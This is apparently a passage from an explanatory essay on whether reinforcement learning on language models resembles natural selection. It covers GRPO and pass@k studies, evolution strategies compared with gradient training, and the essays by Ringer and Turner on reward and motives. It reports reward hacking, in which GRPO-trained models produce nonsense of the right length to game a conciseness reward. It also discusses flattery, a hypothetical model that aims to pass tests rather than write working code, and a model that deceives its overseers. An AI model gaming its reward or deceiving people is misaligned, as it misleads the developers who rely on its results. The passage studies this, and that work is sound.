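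Even the exact match with the replicator equation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation fits anything whose shares change in the way it describes. Raab and colleagues show that if the fitness of each of several competing hypotheses is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the replicator equation becomes a continuous version of Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. A doctor who weighs three diagnoses against test results is therefore following the replicator equation, but we wouldn't infer from this that her beliefs will develop aims of their own.

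The Price equation directly supports one part of the analogy. It implies that any feature that correlates with reward among a model's responses will tend to become more common during training, whether or not the developers wanted it, as length did in the example. Conclusions A and B are about motives and about what happens when conditions change, and the equation has no term for either. Ringer's selection view of reward addresses the separate question of how selection among behaviours bears on motives.

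The replicator equation also cannot introduce new types. Raab and colleagues note that a type with a share of zero keeps a share of zero forever, which is why biologists add a separate term for mutation. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in principle every response a model could write already has some chance of appearing. But policy-gradient training can only reward responses that the model samples, and the model will almost never sample one with a probability of one in a trillion.

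## Does reinforcement learning create new behaviours or only pick among existing ones?

Selection can only work on variants that exist. In nature, they come from mutation, which is mostly copying errors in DNA. In reinforcement learning on language models, they come from sampling, in which a program repeatedly draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. A model that gets the same math problem eight times will usually write eight different attempts, even though its weights stay the same. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether rewarding such attempts can teach a model anything it did not already learn in pretraining.

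### One update with eight attempts

A popular training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate what a typical answer would score. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

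$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the two successful attempts, including any false starts, and pushes down the probability of every token in the six failures, including any correct steps. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65.

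If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage, so the reward has no effect on the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems furthest beyond a model's ability are the most likely to produce groups in which every attempt fails. The reward also has no effect when every attempt succeeds. Many versions of GRPO also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that this penalty still affects the weights when all attempts get the same reward, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem.

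In the earlier example, the model worked the problem out with probability 0.01, so about 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain no worked solution. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four training methods learned nothing on a path-finding task with ten branches of ten nodes each, because the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) never found the path. Two of the methods also estimated the value of intermediate steps. All four succeeded on a smaller version of the task, which the base model solved about 20 per cent of the time.

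Supervised learning can train on worked solutions, so the model doesn't have to produce a correct answer first. With the pretraining loss, gradient descent raises the logit of a correct answer that has probability $p$ at a rate of $1-p$. When $p$ is 0.01, the rate is 0.99, a hundred times the ordinary policy gradient's 0.0099. When $p$ is one in a trillion, the supervised rate is still almost 1, while the policy gradient's is about one trillionth.

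Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism. A language model also samples outputs regardless of the reward they will earn, but it draws on patterns it learned from human writing. If a program picked 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would produce a particular 20-token solution about once in $10^{94}$ tries. A pretrained model may write a correct solution once in a hundred tries.

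### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning adds anything to this supply, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

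Training can raise a model's score on this measure for small $k$ and lower it for large $k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, so pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

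Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run that used eight attempts per problem during training, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Raising the number of attempts during training to 32 helped only slightly.

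A model with many attempts could also reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 school math problems they checked. It also gave high probability to the solutions of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that it could have written them, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning as currently practised makes existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't add new ones.

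### Prolonged training and the results of 2026

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can create new behaviours was ProRL, a training method that Nvidia researchers published in 2025. It trains a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and periodically resets the reference model that the trained model is penalised for drifting from. The researchers reported that the trained model found solutions that the base model had not.

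Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested two ProRL models on 3,404 questions, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Some large improvements disappeared with more attempts. On a graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded 96 per cent of the time with one attempt and the base model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the first version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL therefore extended what the model could solve on a few tasks, but lost more than it gained overall.

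A gain of this kind can also be due to chance in sampling. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256. Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined 20 released models, including the second ProRL model, and counted a problem as newly solved if the base model had finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5 per cent held up as real gains. In one batch of 121, the base model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or using a known approach more reliably. However, all 20 models started from base models that had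 already learned to reason at length, which may have left reinforcement learning less to add.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute what a fall in pass@256 means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256 but can make the model's attempts more alike. When they trained a 7-billion-weight model for 20 passes through a set of math problems, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others.

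In another run, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training would have had no effect with GRPO, but they gave failures a reward of −1, so the updates could make failed attempts less likely and shift probability to approaches the model had rarely tried. These results show that the total can fall even when there are real gains, but it is hard to say how many of the gains are new, because 256 attempts can miss a rare solution.

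The total doesn't always fall, either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports that pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That explains the problems the base model could solve, but not the 2.4-point rise in pass@256.

They also looked inside the model and found that its internal signals of a reasoning mistake became no clearer during training. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features linked to reasoning were inactive early in training and active by the end, which the paper interprets as new machinery. But a feature may already exist before it becomes active, so this evidence is inconclusive.

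### Experiments with a known supply

Nobody knows exactly which solutions pretraining supplied to an ordinary model. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the entire pretraining corpus, nine million short puzzle games. In a typical game a key opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The researchers controlled how often the corpus showed a player switching to the hammer after the key had failed twice.

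When the switch appeared in one in 23 such decisions in the corpus, nine of ten training runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch when the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won was about 35. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 frequency. At least in these very small models, the limit therefore depended partly on the amount of training.

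In natural selection, too, a beneficial mutation often dies out by chance while it has only a few carriers. *ROSS* (2026) gives a possible parallel from a language model. At three points in training, the model solved one hard problem in 1, 3 and 2 of eight attempts, but at the next two points it failed all eight.

The puzzle experiment also produced behaviour that selection among separate responses cannot explain. In one run, the model never sampled the alternative tool on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned on the other obstacles to switch tools after a failure, and because it uses the same weights for every obstacle, the habit spread to one where reward had never reinforced it.

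In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both, and then applied reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Models that knew only one strategy levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent accuracy. A model that knew both, and at first chose between them at random, learned which strategy suited which puzzle and reached at least 95 per cent. Reinforcement learning also made individual strategies more accurate, but the researchers never saw a new strategy emerge.

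*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that better execution can still let a model solve new problems. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole solution about once in 55 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95 per cent, it succeeds about once in 13. The base model could already do every step, but nobody would have found the complete solution by sampling that model. Whether training has created a new behaviour therefore depends partly on whether we count steps or whole solutions as behaviours.

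How far models trained with reinforcement learning can combine skills seems to depend on the task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models trained to write simulation programs could combine skills they had learned separately, whereas *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two math skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both. In both studies, performance stayed near zero on most problems that called for a qualitatively different approach. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced real gains with 128 attempts per problem, but only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult but within reach.

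Developers can also add variants on purpose. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that began each of three rounds by training the model on written solutions to about 20 hard problems. Ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points relative to the base models, while the version with added solutions raised it by 9.8.

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using solutions it could already produce, and sometimes extends them through practice, combination and longer training. All of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, mostly on problems with short, checkable answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the models with the largest training runs.

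### What each answer means for the first reply

If training mostly re-weights existing behaviours, it resembles selection on differences already present in a population, which biologists call standing variation. Dog breeders rely heavily on such differences when they produce a larger or calmer breed in a few generations. The replicator equation describes this process well, including how it tends to use up the variation it depends on. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent, leaving fewer failures to contrast with the successes.

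But this version of the reply weakens the analogy with human evolution, because the variants come largely from human text. The ancestral humans in Pope's objection had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas a pretrained model already has the concepts its developers care about. Its attempts can differ in how honest or careful they are, but also in how flattering or deceptive, because human writing contains all of these behaviours. Reward can therefore make a bad human habit more common without creating anything alien.

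If reinforcement learning can keep building on its own successes, the reply supports more of the original worry. Natural selection produced eyes and wings by accumulating small changes, with each generation's variants arising from the survivors of the last. Longer training could similarly move a model away from human examples and towards whatever earns reward, making its behaviour in new conditions harder to predict from the text it first learned. The reply therefore involves a trade-off, because training looks most like selection when it only re-weights what pretraining supplied, which is also when it is least likely to take a model as far from its starting point as evolution took living things.

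## Do evolutionary search and gradient training produce different models?

Two training processes can follow the same average gradient and still produce different motives, because noise helps determine which of several equally rewarded motives a model learns. Researchers can look for such differences by training the same network twice, once with gradients and once by randomly mutating the weights and favouring the mutants that score well. If both methods produce similar networks, critics of the evolution analogy can't base their argument on the difference between mutation and gradients.

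### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies are a family of algorithms that train a network by random mutation. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of them on all the weights of language models with billions of weights. Their version repeats four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add a different random number to every weight of every copy. If $\theta$ is the list of original weights, copy $n$ has the weights $\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_n$, where $\varepsilon_n$ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and $\sigma$ sets the size of the mutations.
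2. Let every copy attempt the training tasks, and record its reward $R_n$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage $Z_n$ with the same formula as in GRPO, so that copies that did better than average get a positive number.
4. Move the original weights towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly, with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n\,\varepsilon_n.$$

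The new $\theta$ combines every mutation in proportion to its score. The algorithm then discards all the copies and uses this $\theta$, rather than any single copy, as the next parent.

Evolution strategies lack credit assignment, the process of working out which parts of a system were responsible for a good or bad result. Each copy of the model gets a single score, which doesn't show which of its billions of mutations helped. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and raising the first improves the score while changing the second has no effect. If a copy changes both and scores better, the score doesn't show that the first weight was responsible.

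| Copy | Mutation of first weight | Mutation of second weight | Reward | $Z_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.8 | 3 | +1.34 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 2 | +0.45 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.34 |

Step 4 correctly raises the first weight by $0.78\alpha$, but it also raises the useless second weight by $0.47\alpha$ because that weight happened to be high in the best copy and low in the worst. With enough copies, these chance effects cancel out, but Qiu and colleagues used just 30 copies for models with billions of weights.

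Backpropagation, the calculation that yields the gradient, would give the second weight a slope of exactly zero. GRPO doesn't assign credit among the steps of an attempt, but it does calculate how each weight affected the probability of each token. Evolution strategies do neither. They only have to run the model, which saves memory and allows rewards that depend on several responses at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them because its reward depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to a separate answer about its own knowledge.

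### Where the two methods agree

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a result similar to Sourbut's for a single network that mutates over and over. If a mutation changes the loss $U$ by $\Delta U$, the network keeps it with probability $\min(1,e^{-\beta\Delta U})$, so it always keeps improvements and sometimes keeps harmful changes, less often when $\beta$ is large. For small mutations, the weights $x$ then follow

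$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U+\text{random noise},$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus noise.

They checked this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. One had 90 weights, and the other had eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. When these networks kept only mutations that did not increase the loss, the average of many evolutionary runs almost matched the network trained by gradient descent, weight by weight. In a further test, they let the network keep some harmful mutations. Single runs then looked little like gradient descent, and the match appeared only in the average of 1,000 runs.

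The proof applies to the average of many runs, which limits what it implies for the evolution analogy, because a developer releases a single trained network. If half the runs produced a program that looks for doors and half produced one that looks for red things, the average would not show which program a particular run had produced. Smaller mutations don't solve this when the network sometimes keeps harmful changes, because the pull of the gradient and the variance of the noise both shrink in proportion to $\sigma^2$. Once the runs scatter, even their average can differ from gradient descent, because the average slope across them need not equal the slope at their average position.

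Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, studied a greedier method that tries many random mutations and keeps only the best. They proved that its steps approach those of gradient descent as the mutations get smaller and the number of mutants goes to infinity, and they tested the comparison on handwritten digits. The second condition is hard to approximate because, by their formula, only about one random direction in 60 million is within 80 degrees of the gradient in a network with 1,000 weights, and the odds worsen rapidly as the network grows.

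In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew the weights of small networks at random instead of improving them gradually, and kept the draws that fitted the training examples. These networks generalised to new examples much as trained ones do. This suggests that, for such networks, most weight settings that fit the data also generalise, so the search method hardly matters. But guessing is only practical on tiny problems. If a random network had an even chance of getting each of 30 yes-or-no examples right, about one draw in a billion would get them all right. The result also concerns test examples drawn from the same source as the training data, whereas the evolution analogy is about what happens when conditions change.

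### Large mutations favour tolerant networks

Evolution strategies increase the average reward of the mutated copies. When mutations are large, this is no longer the same as following the gradient of the reward, because a setting of the weights does well only if its neighbours do well too. Suppose the reward is $10-100x^2$ near one peak and $9-10x^2$ near another, where $x$ is the distance from the peak. Averaged over mutations of size $\sigma$ around each peak, the rewards are $10-100\sigma^2$ and $9-10\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.02$, the taller, sharper peak has the higher average, at 9.96 against 9.00. With $\sigma=0.2$, its average is only 6, while the lower, broader peak still averages 8.6.

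In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how well networks trained by different methods tolerate random changes to their weights. They trained networks of about 167,000 weights to control a simulated humanoid robot, using evolution strategies, a policy-gradient method, and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best 5 per cent of a population and mutates them. They then added random noise to the weights of ten networks from each method, all of which walked about equally well. The networks trained with evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance than those trained with the other two methods.

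But the policy-gradient networks were also significantly more tolerant than those from the genetic algorithm, so evolutionary methods produced both the most and the least tolerant networks. Mutation size probably explains more of this than whether a method is evolutionary. The genetic algorithm used mutations about nine times smaller, because larger ones destabilised it.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the method nonetheless amounts to finite differences, a standard way of estimating slopes by comparing rewards at nearby points. It proves that the difference between the two calculations vanishes as the number of copies grows. This doesn't refute Lehman and colleagues, because a slope measured between two distant points can differ greatly from the slope at either point. Lehman and colleagues also say that the method comes to resemble gradient descent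 when $\sigma$ is small.

### Language models trained both ways

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points and GRPO by 21. The largest relative difference was on the smallest model, where accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent with evolution strategies and only to 0.5 per cent with GRPO. Before training, that model almost never solved a puzzle, so GRPO had almost no successes to reward. Evolution strategies mutate the model's weights, which can produce responses that the original model would hardly ever write.

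In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the Countdown test on two of the same models. They used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO, and found that evolution strategies no longer had an advantage over GRPO.

| Model | Experiment | Accuracy with GRPO (%) | Accuracy with evolution strategies (%) |
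|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues (best GRPO setting) | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues (best GRPO setting) | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |

Much of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline. GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and both models, though usually by only a few points. Evolutionary search still came remarkably close for a method that uses only 30 random mutations per step.

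In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO, a gradient method. After the first task, Countdown, accuracy had risen from 20.5 per cent to 75.1 per cent with evolution strategies and 74.5 per cent with GRPO. But evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, and in an almost perpendicular direction.

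Almost all of that movement was random drift. If the reward had no influence at all, $T$ steps would carry $d$ weights an expected squared distance of

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

With their settings ($\alpha=0.00075$, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 copies), the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and they measured 87.28. After all four tasks and 400 steps, it gives 173.2, and they measured 173.00. The model still learns because drift in most directions hardly affects its performance, while the tiny useful part of each step adds up. Models with weights partway between the two trained sets worked about as well as the two trained models.

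This matters for motives that earn the same reward. In the idealised, noise-free version of GRPO that Hoy and colleagues analyse, gradient descent doesn't move the weights along directions that leave the reward unchanged, while evolution strategies move them randomly along those directions. A gradient-trained model would then tend to keep the inclinations pretraining gave it unless they lowered its reward, while an evolved model could lose them by chance. But real GRPO is also noisy, and changes that raise the reward can bring other changes with them, as happened with Alice and Bob. Hoy and colleagues measured how much training on one task changed the model's behaviour on the other three, though they did not measure motives. The change on the other tasks averaged 0.53 times the change on the trained task for evolution strategies and 0.23 times for GRPO, but this ratio varied widely across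 the three runs.

Researchers disagree about whether the drift destroys old abilities. When Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown, evolution strategies reduced its accuracy on an unrelated common-sense test by about 10 per cent from its best level, while accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found mixed results after the four tasks. Evolution strategies lowered a general-knowledge score from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 78.3. But on a test of following instructions, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

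Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attribute the forgetting to overfitting, because the earlier experiment used only 200 training examples per task. In their runs, models mostly kept their other abilities under suitable settings, and a small set of the larger weight changes accounted for the gain on the trained task. So how far a model's weights move is a poor measure of how much its abilities have changed.

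Ba and colleagues also found that evolution strategies, the more literally evolutionary method, preserved more variation than GRPO. They trained three models on school math problems, giving both methods the same amount of computation. GRPO improved accuracy on a single attempt more, but in 15 of 18 comparisons the GRPO-trained model solved fewer problems than its base model when both had 16 or 32 attempts at each problem. Evolution strategies raised the average score at 1, 16 and 32 attempts. Yue and colleagues had also found that GRPO reduced variation.

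Part of their explanation is that different copies succeed on different problems. If one copy solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and another never does, and each tries once, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If a single model with the same average success rate, 20 per cent, tries twice, the chance is only 36 per cent. This advantage comes from having several copies, but training ends with one model. Ba and colleagues prove that an update raises the model's success rate over several attempts if a mixture weighted towards the better copies beats the current model by more than the update could lose.

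### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Qiu and colleagues tested for it by training a 7-billion-weight model to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer was in length to the shortest correct one, so nonsense of the right length would earn the full reward. With little or no penalty for moving away from the base model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced such nonsense. Models trained with evolution strategies never produced it in four runs at each of two settings, even though they had no such penalty.

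They suggest two reasons. The first is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, so an attempt occasionally produces a nonsense symbol, which the reward then reinforces. The mutated copies in evolution strategies always chose their most likely token, so a copy could write nonsense only if its mutated weights made nonsense the most likely output. The second is that evolution strategies reward the average performance of many nearby sets of weights, so a trick that works for only one set adds little to the average.

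Neither reason shows that evolutionary search prevents reward hacking in general. The experiment covered one model and one artificial reward, and a stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking. The argument about clouds applies only to fragile tricks, which small changes to the weights would break. Flattery probably survives such changes. If so, averaging over nearby copies would not discourage it and might favour it over a more fragile honest solution. The follow-up experiments by Abdi, Hoy, Ba and their colleagues focus on accuracy, forgetting and variety, and do not settle whether the difference in hacking is reliable.

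### A concession by an optimist

One defender of an optimistic view of alignment conceded in an online discussion that effective evolution strategies would weaken his entire case. He expected evolutionary methods to remain too weak because, unlike gradient descent, they cannot use the effect of each individual weight.

The experiments count against that expectation. Evolution strategies can improve language models with billions of weights, using an amount of compute comparable to GRPO's. But all four sets of experiments started from a model that gradient descent had already trained on human text. They show that mutation can adjust such a model, which is much easier than building one from random weights.

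Pope's conclusion is better supported than his prediction. Evolution strategies mutate the trained weights, so whatever the model has learned passes to the next round. Even if every developer switched to them, training would still lack the genetic bottleneck behind his main objection. The drift is a more serious concern for the defender, because a method that doesn't identify which weights matter may change behaviour that nobody was testing.

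### How much the search method explains

In these experiments, the starting model and the training setup matter more to what a model can do than the choice between mutation and gradients. In the Countdown results of Qiu and colleagues, evolution strategies reached 14.4 to 66.8 per cent accuracy, depending on the base model, and beat the best reinforcement learning result on the same model by 2 to 28 points. The two GRPO results on the same 1.5-billion-weight model differed by 42 points, more than any of those margins. The small-network results also support this, since the data and the network's structure seem to determine most of how such a network generalises.

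The search method matters more for traits that the reward doesn't determine, such as tolerance of noise, variety, and behaviour on other tasks. The reward also doesn't determine which of several equally rewarded motives a model develops, so the similar accuracy of the two methods is weak evidence that they would produce similar motives. Even for these traits, a method's settings can matter as much as its type. When Hoy and colleagues ran evolution strategies for 100 steps per task, the model's performance on earlier tasks stayed about as stable as under GRPO, but with 300 steps it fell sharply.

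## When a behaviour is rewarded, what is selected inside the model?

The evolution analogy is about why a model behaves as it does, but a grader scores only the behaviour. Suppose one model solves a programming problem because it is trying to write working code, and another solves it because it is trying to pass the tests. Both earn the same reward, and their behaviour looks the same until a test is wrong. Whether training favours either motive depends on what an update changes inside the network. Two widely read essays from 2022 describe that change differently.

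### Ringer's dog breeder

In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the model doesn't receive the reward, because only the training algorithm uses the score. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer (2022) says he used to make the common mistake of comparing this process to giving a dog a biscuit whenever it sits. The dog likes biscuits, so it learns to sit to get more of them. Ringer imagines what a conscious model would notice of its training. It would wake up with no memories, act, pass out, and wake up again with a slightly different mind.

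He instead compares training to a breeder who asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually the breeder has a dog that sits on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit. On this view, reward is a rule for choosing weights, and it is an open question whether the chosen weights make the model want anything.

Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When it was moved to the left, the agent still went right. According to Ringer, this happened because training favoured anything that led to the coin, and going right had always led to it. Someone who thinks of reward as an incentive would have to explain why an agent that wanted the coin stopped wanting it.

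Ringer also distinguishes two dangers that people tend to confuse. The first is that people may approve of a bad answer because they can't see what is wrong with it, and training will then make such answers more common whatever the model's motives are. The second is that training may favour a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with approval, and that model might deceive people deliberately. Ringer was once certain that capable models would behave well in training for the sake of reward. He later came to think that this could happen only after training had made a model goal-directed.

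Ringer goes too far, though, in calling it obvious that a model will never learn the goal "get more reward". A commenter objected that training on a simple enough reward function might produce a model that pursues exactly what the function measures. Ringer replied with the example of a reward that counts how often the letter e appears in the output, and a model that tries to write as many e's as possible. He would still call this model an e-maximiser rather than a reward-maximiser, but the two would make identical choices until somebody changed the reward.

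### Turner's account of what reward strengthens

Alex Turner (2022) made a similar argument earlier that year in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and Ringer describes his own essay as largely a restatement of it. Turner developed the idea with Quintin Pope, the critic of the evolution analogy. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents.

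His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends and is mostly thinking about the pizza and the friends. The taste triggers credit assignment in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby, expecting to have fun with everyone, and deciding to lift the slice. If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the same process would have strengthened that thought and moved them a little closer to caring about reward for its own sake.

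Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash and cans at the time, so each press strengthens its trash-related habits. The robot may later work out what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since its training never strengthened any tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. The robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it could change the robot into one that no longer puts trash away.

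In the original essay, Turner claimed that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients. An update changes the weights in whatever way most readily makes the same output more likely, and this may strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the output. He revised the claim to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and so forms habits of thought in the network. He later added that the essay is about model-free policy gradients, where the agent doesn't choose its actions by predicting their rewards.

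Turner also relies on conclusion A of the evolution analogy, although he developed his view with one of the analogy's critics. He argues that human evolution is a counterexample to the common inference that if developers select agents for high reward, they will get agents that pursue reward.

### When two motives always agree

A small calculation shows what a policy gradient does when two motives earn the same reward. Suppose a network decides whether to approach an object by computing $y=w_d\,d+w_r\,r$, where $d$ is 1 for a door and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is 1 for something red and 0 otherwise. It approaches with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-y})$. After an approach with advantage $A$, the weights change by

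$$\Delta w_d=\eta A(1-p)\,d,\qquad \Delta w_r=\eta A(1-p)\,r.$$

If every door in training is red and nothing else is, $d$ always equals $r$ and both weights change by the same amount. Suppose $w_d$ starts at 0 and $w_r$ at −1, and training adds 3 to each. The chance of approaching a red door rises from 27 to 99 per cent. If the network then chooses between a blue door and a red curtain, using a softmax over their scores of 3 and 2, it chooses the door 73 per cent of the time. If the starting weights had been swapped, training would have produced the same rewards, but the network would choose the door only 27 per cent of the time.

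Existing concepts can also affect how much each motive gains. If the network represents redness as 2 instead of 1, each update changes $w_r$ twice as much, and that change is then multiplied by the doubled signal. Redness therefore gains four times as much influence over the decision as being a door does. Real networks are far more complicated, but this is one way pretraining could favour one motive over another when both earn the same reward.

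Both essays are compatible with this calculation, but they imply different results when a model can reach the same rewarded action through different lines of thought. Ringer's breeder keeps any dog that sits, so two sets of attempts with equally good outcomes should have much the same effect on the model. Turner's account implies that the effect also depends on what the model was thinking during the attempts.

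A reasoning model writes out much of that thinking as text. GRPO raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, so if successful attempts contain many thoughts about cheating, such thoughts should become more common even if no attempt ends in cheating. Ringer could explain this by counting each written thought as a behaviour, but his example of dogs that either sit or don't gives no reason to expect this effect.

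### One dog, and only small steps

A common objection to Ringer's comparison is that model training has no equivalent of the population of dogs. A breeder also doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas gradient descent requires calculating how each weight affects the result. One commenter proposed a different story, in which a trainer scans a single dog's brain while it tries to sit, alters the brain to make sitting more likely, erases the dog's memory and tries again. This is closer to policy-gradient training, in which a single model's responses compete with each other but whole models do not.

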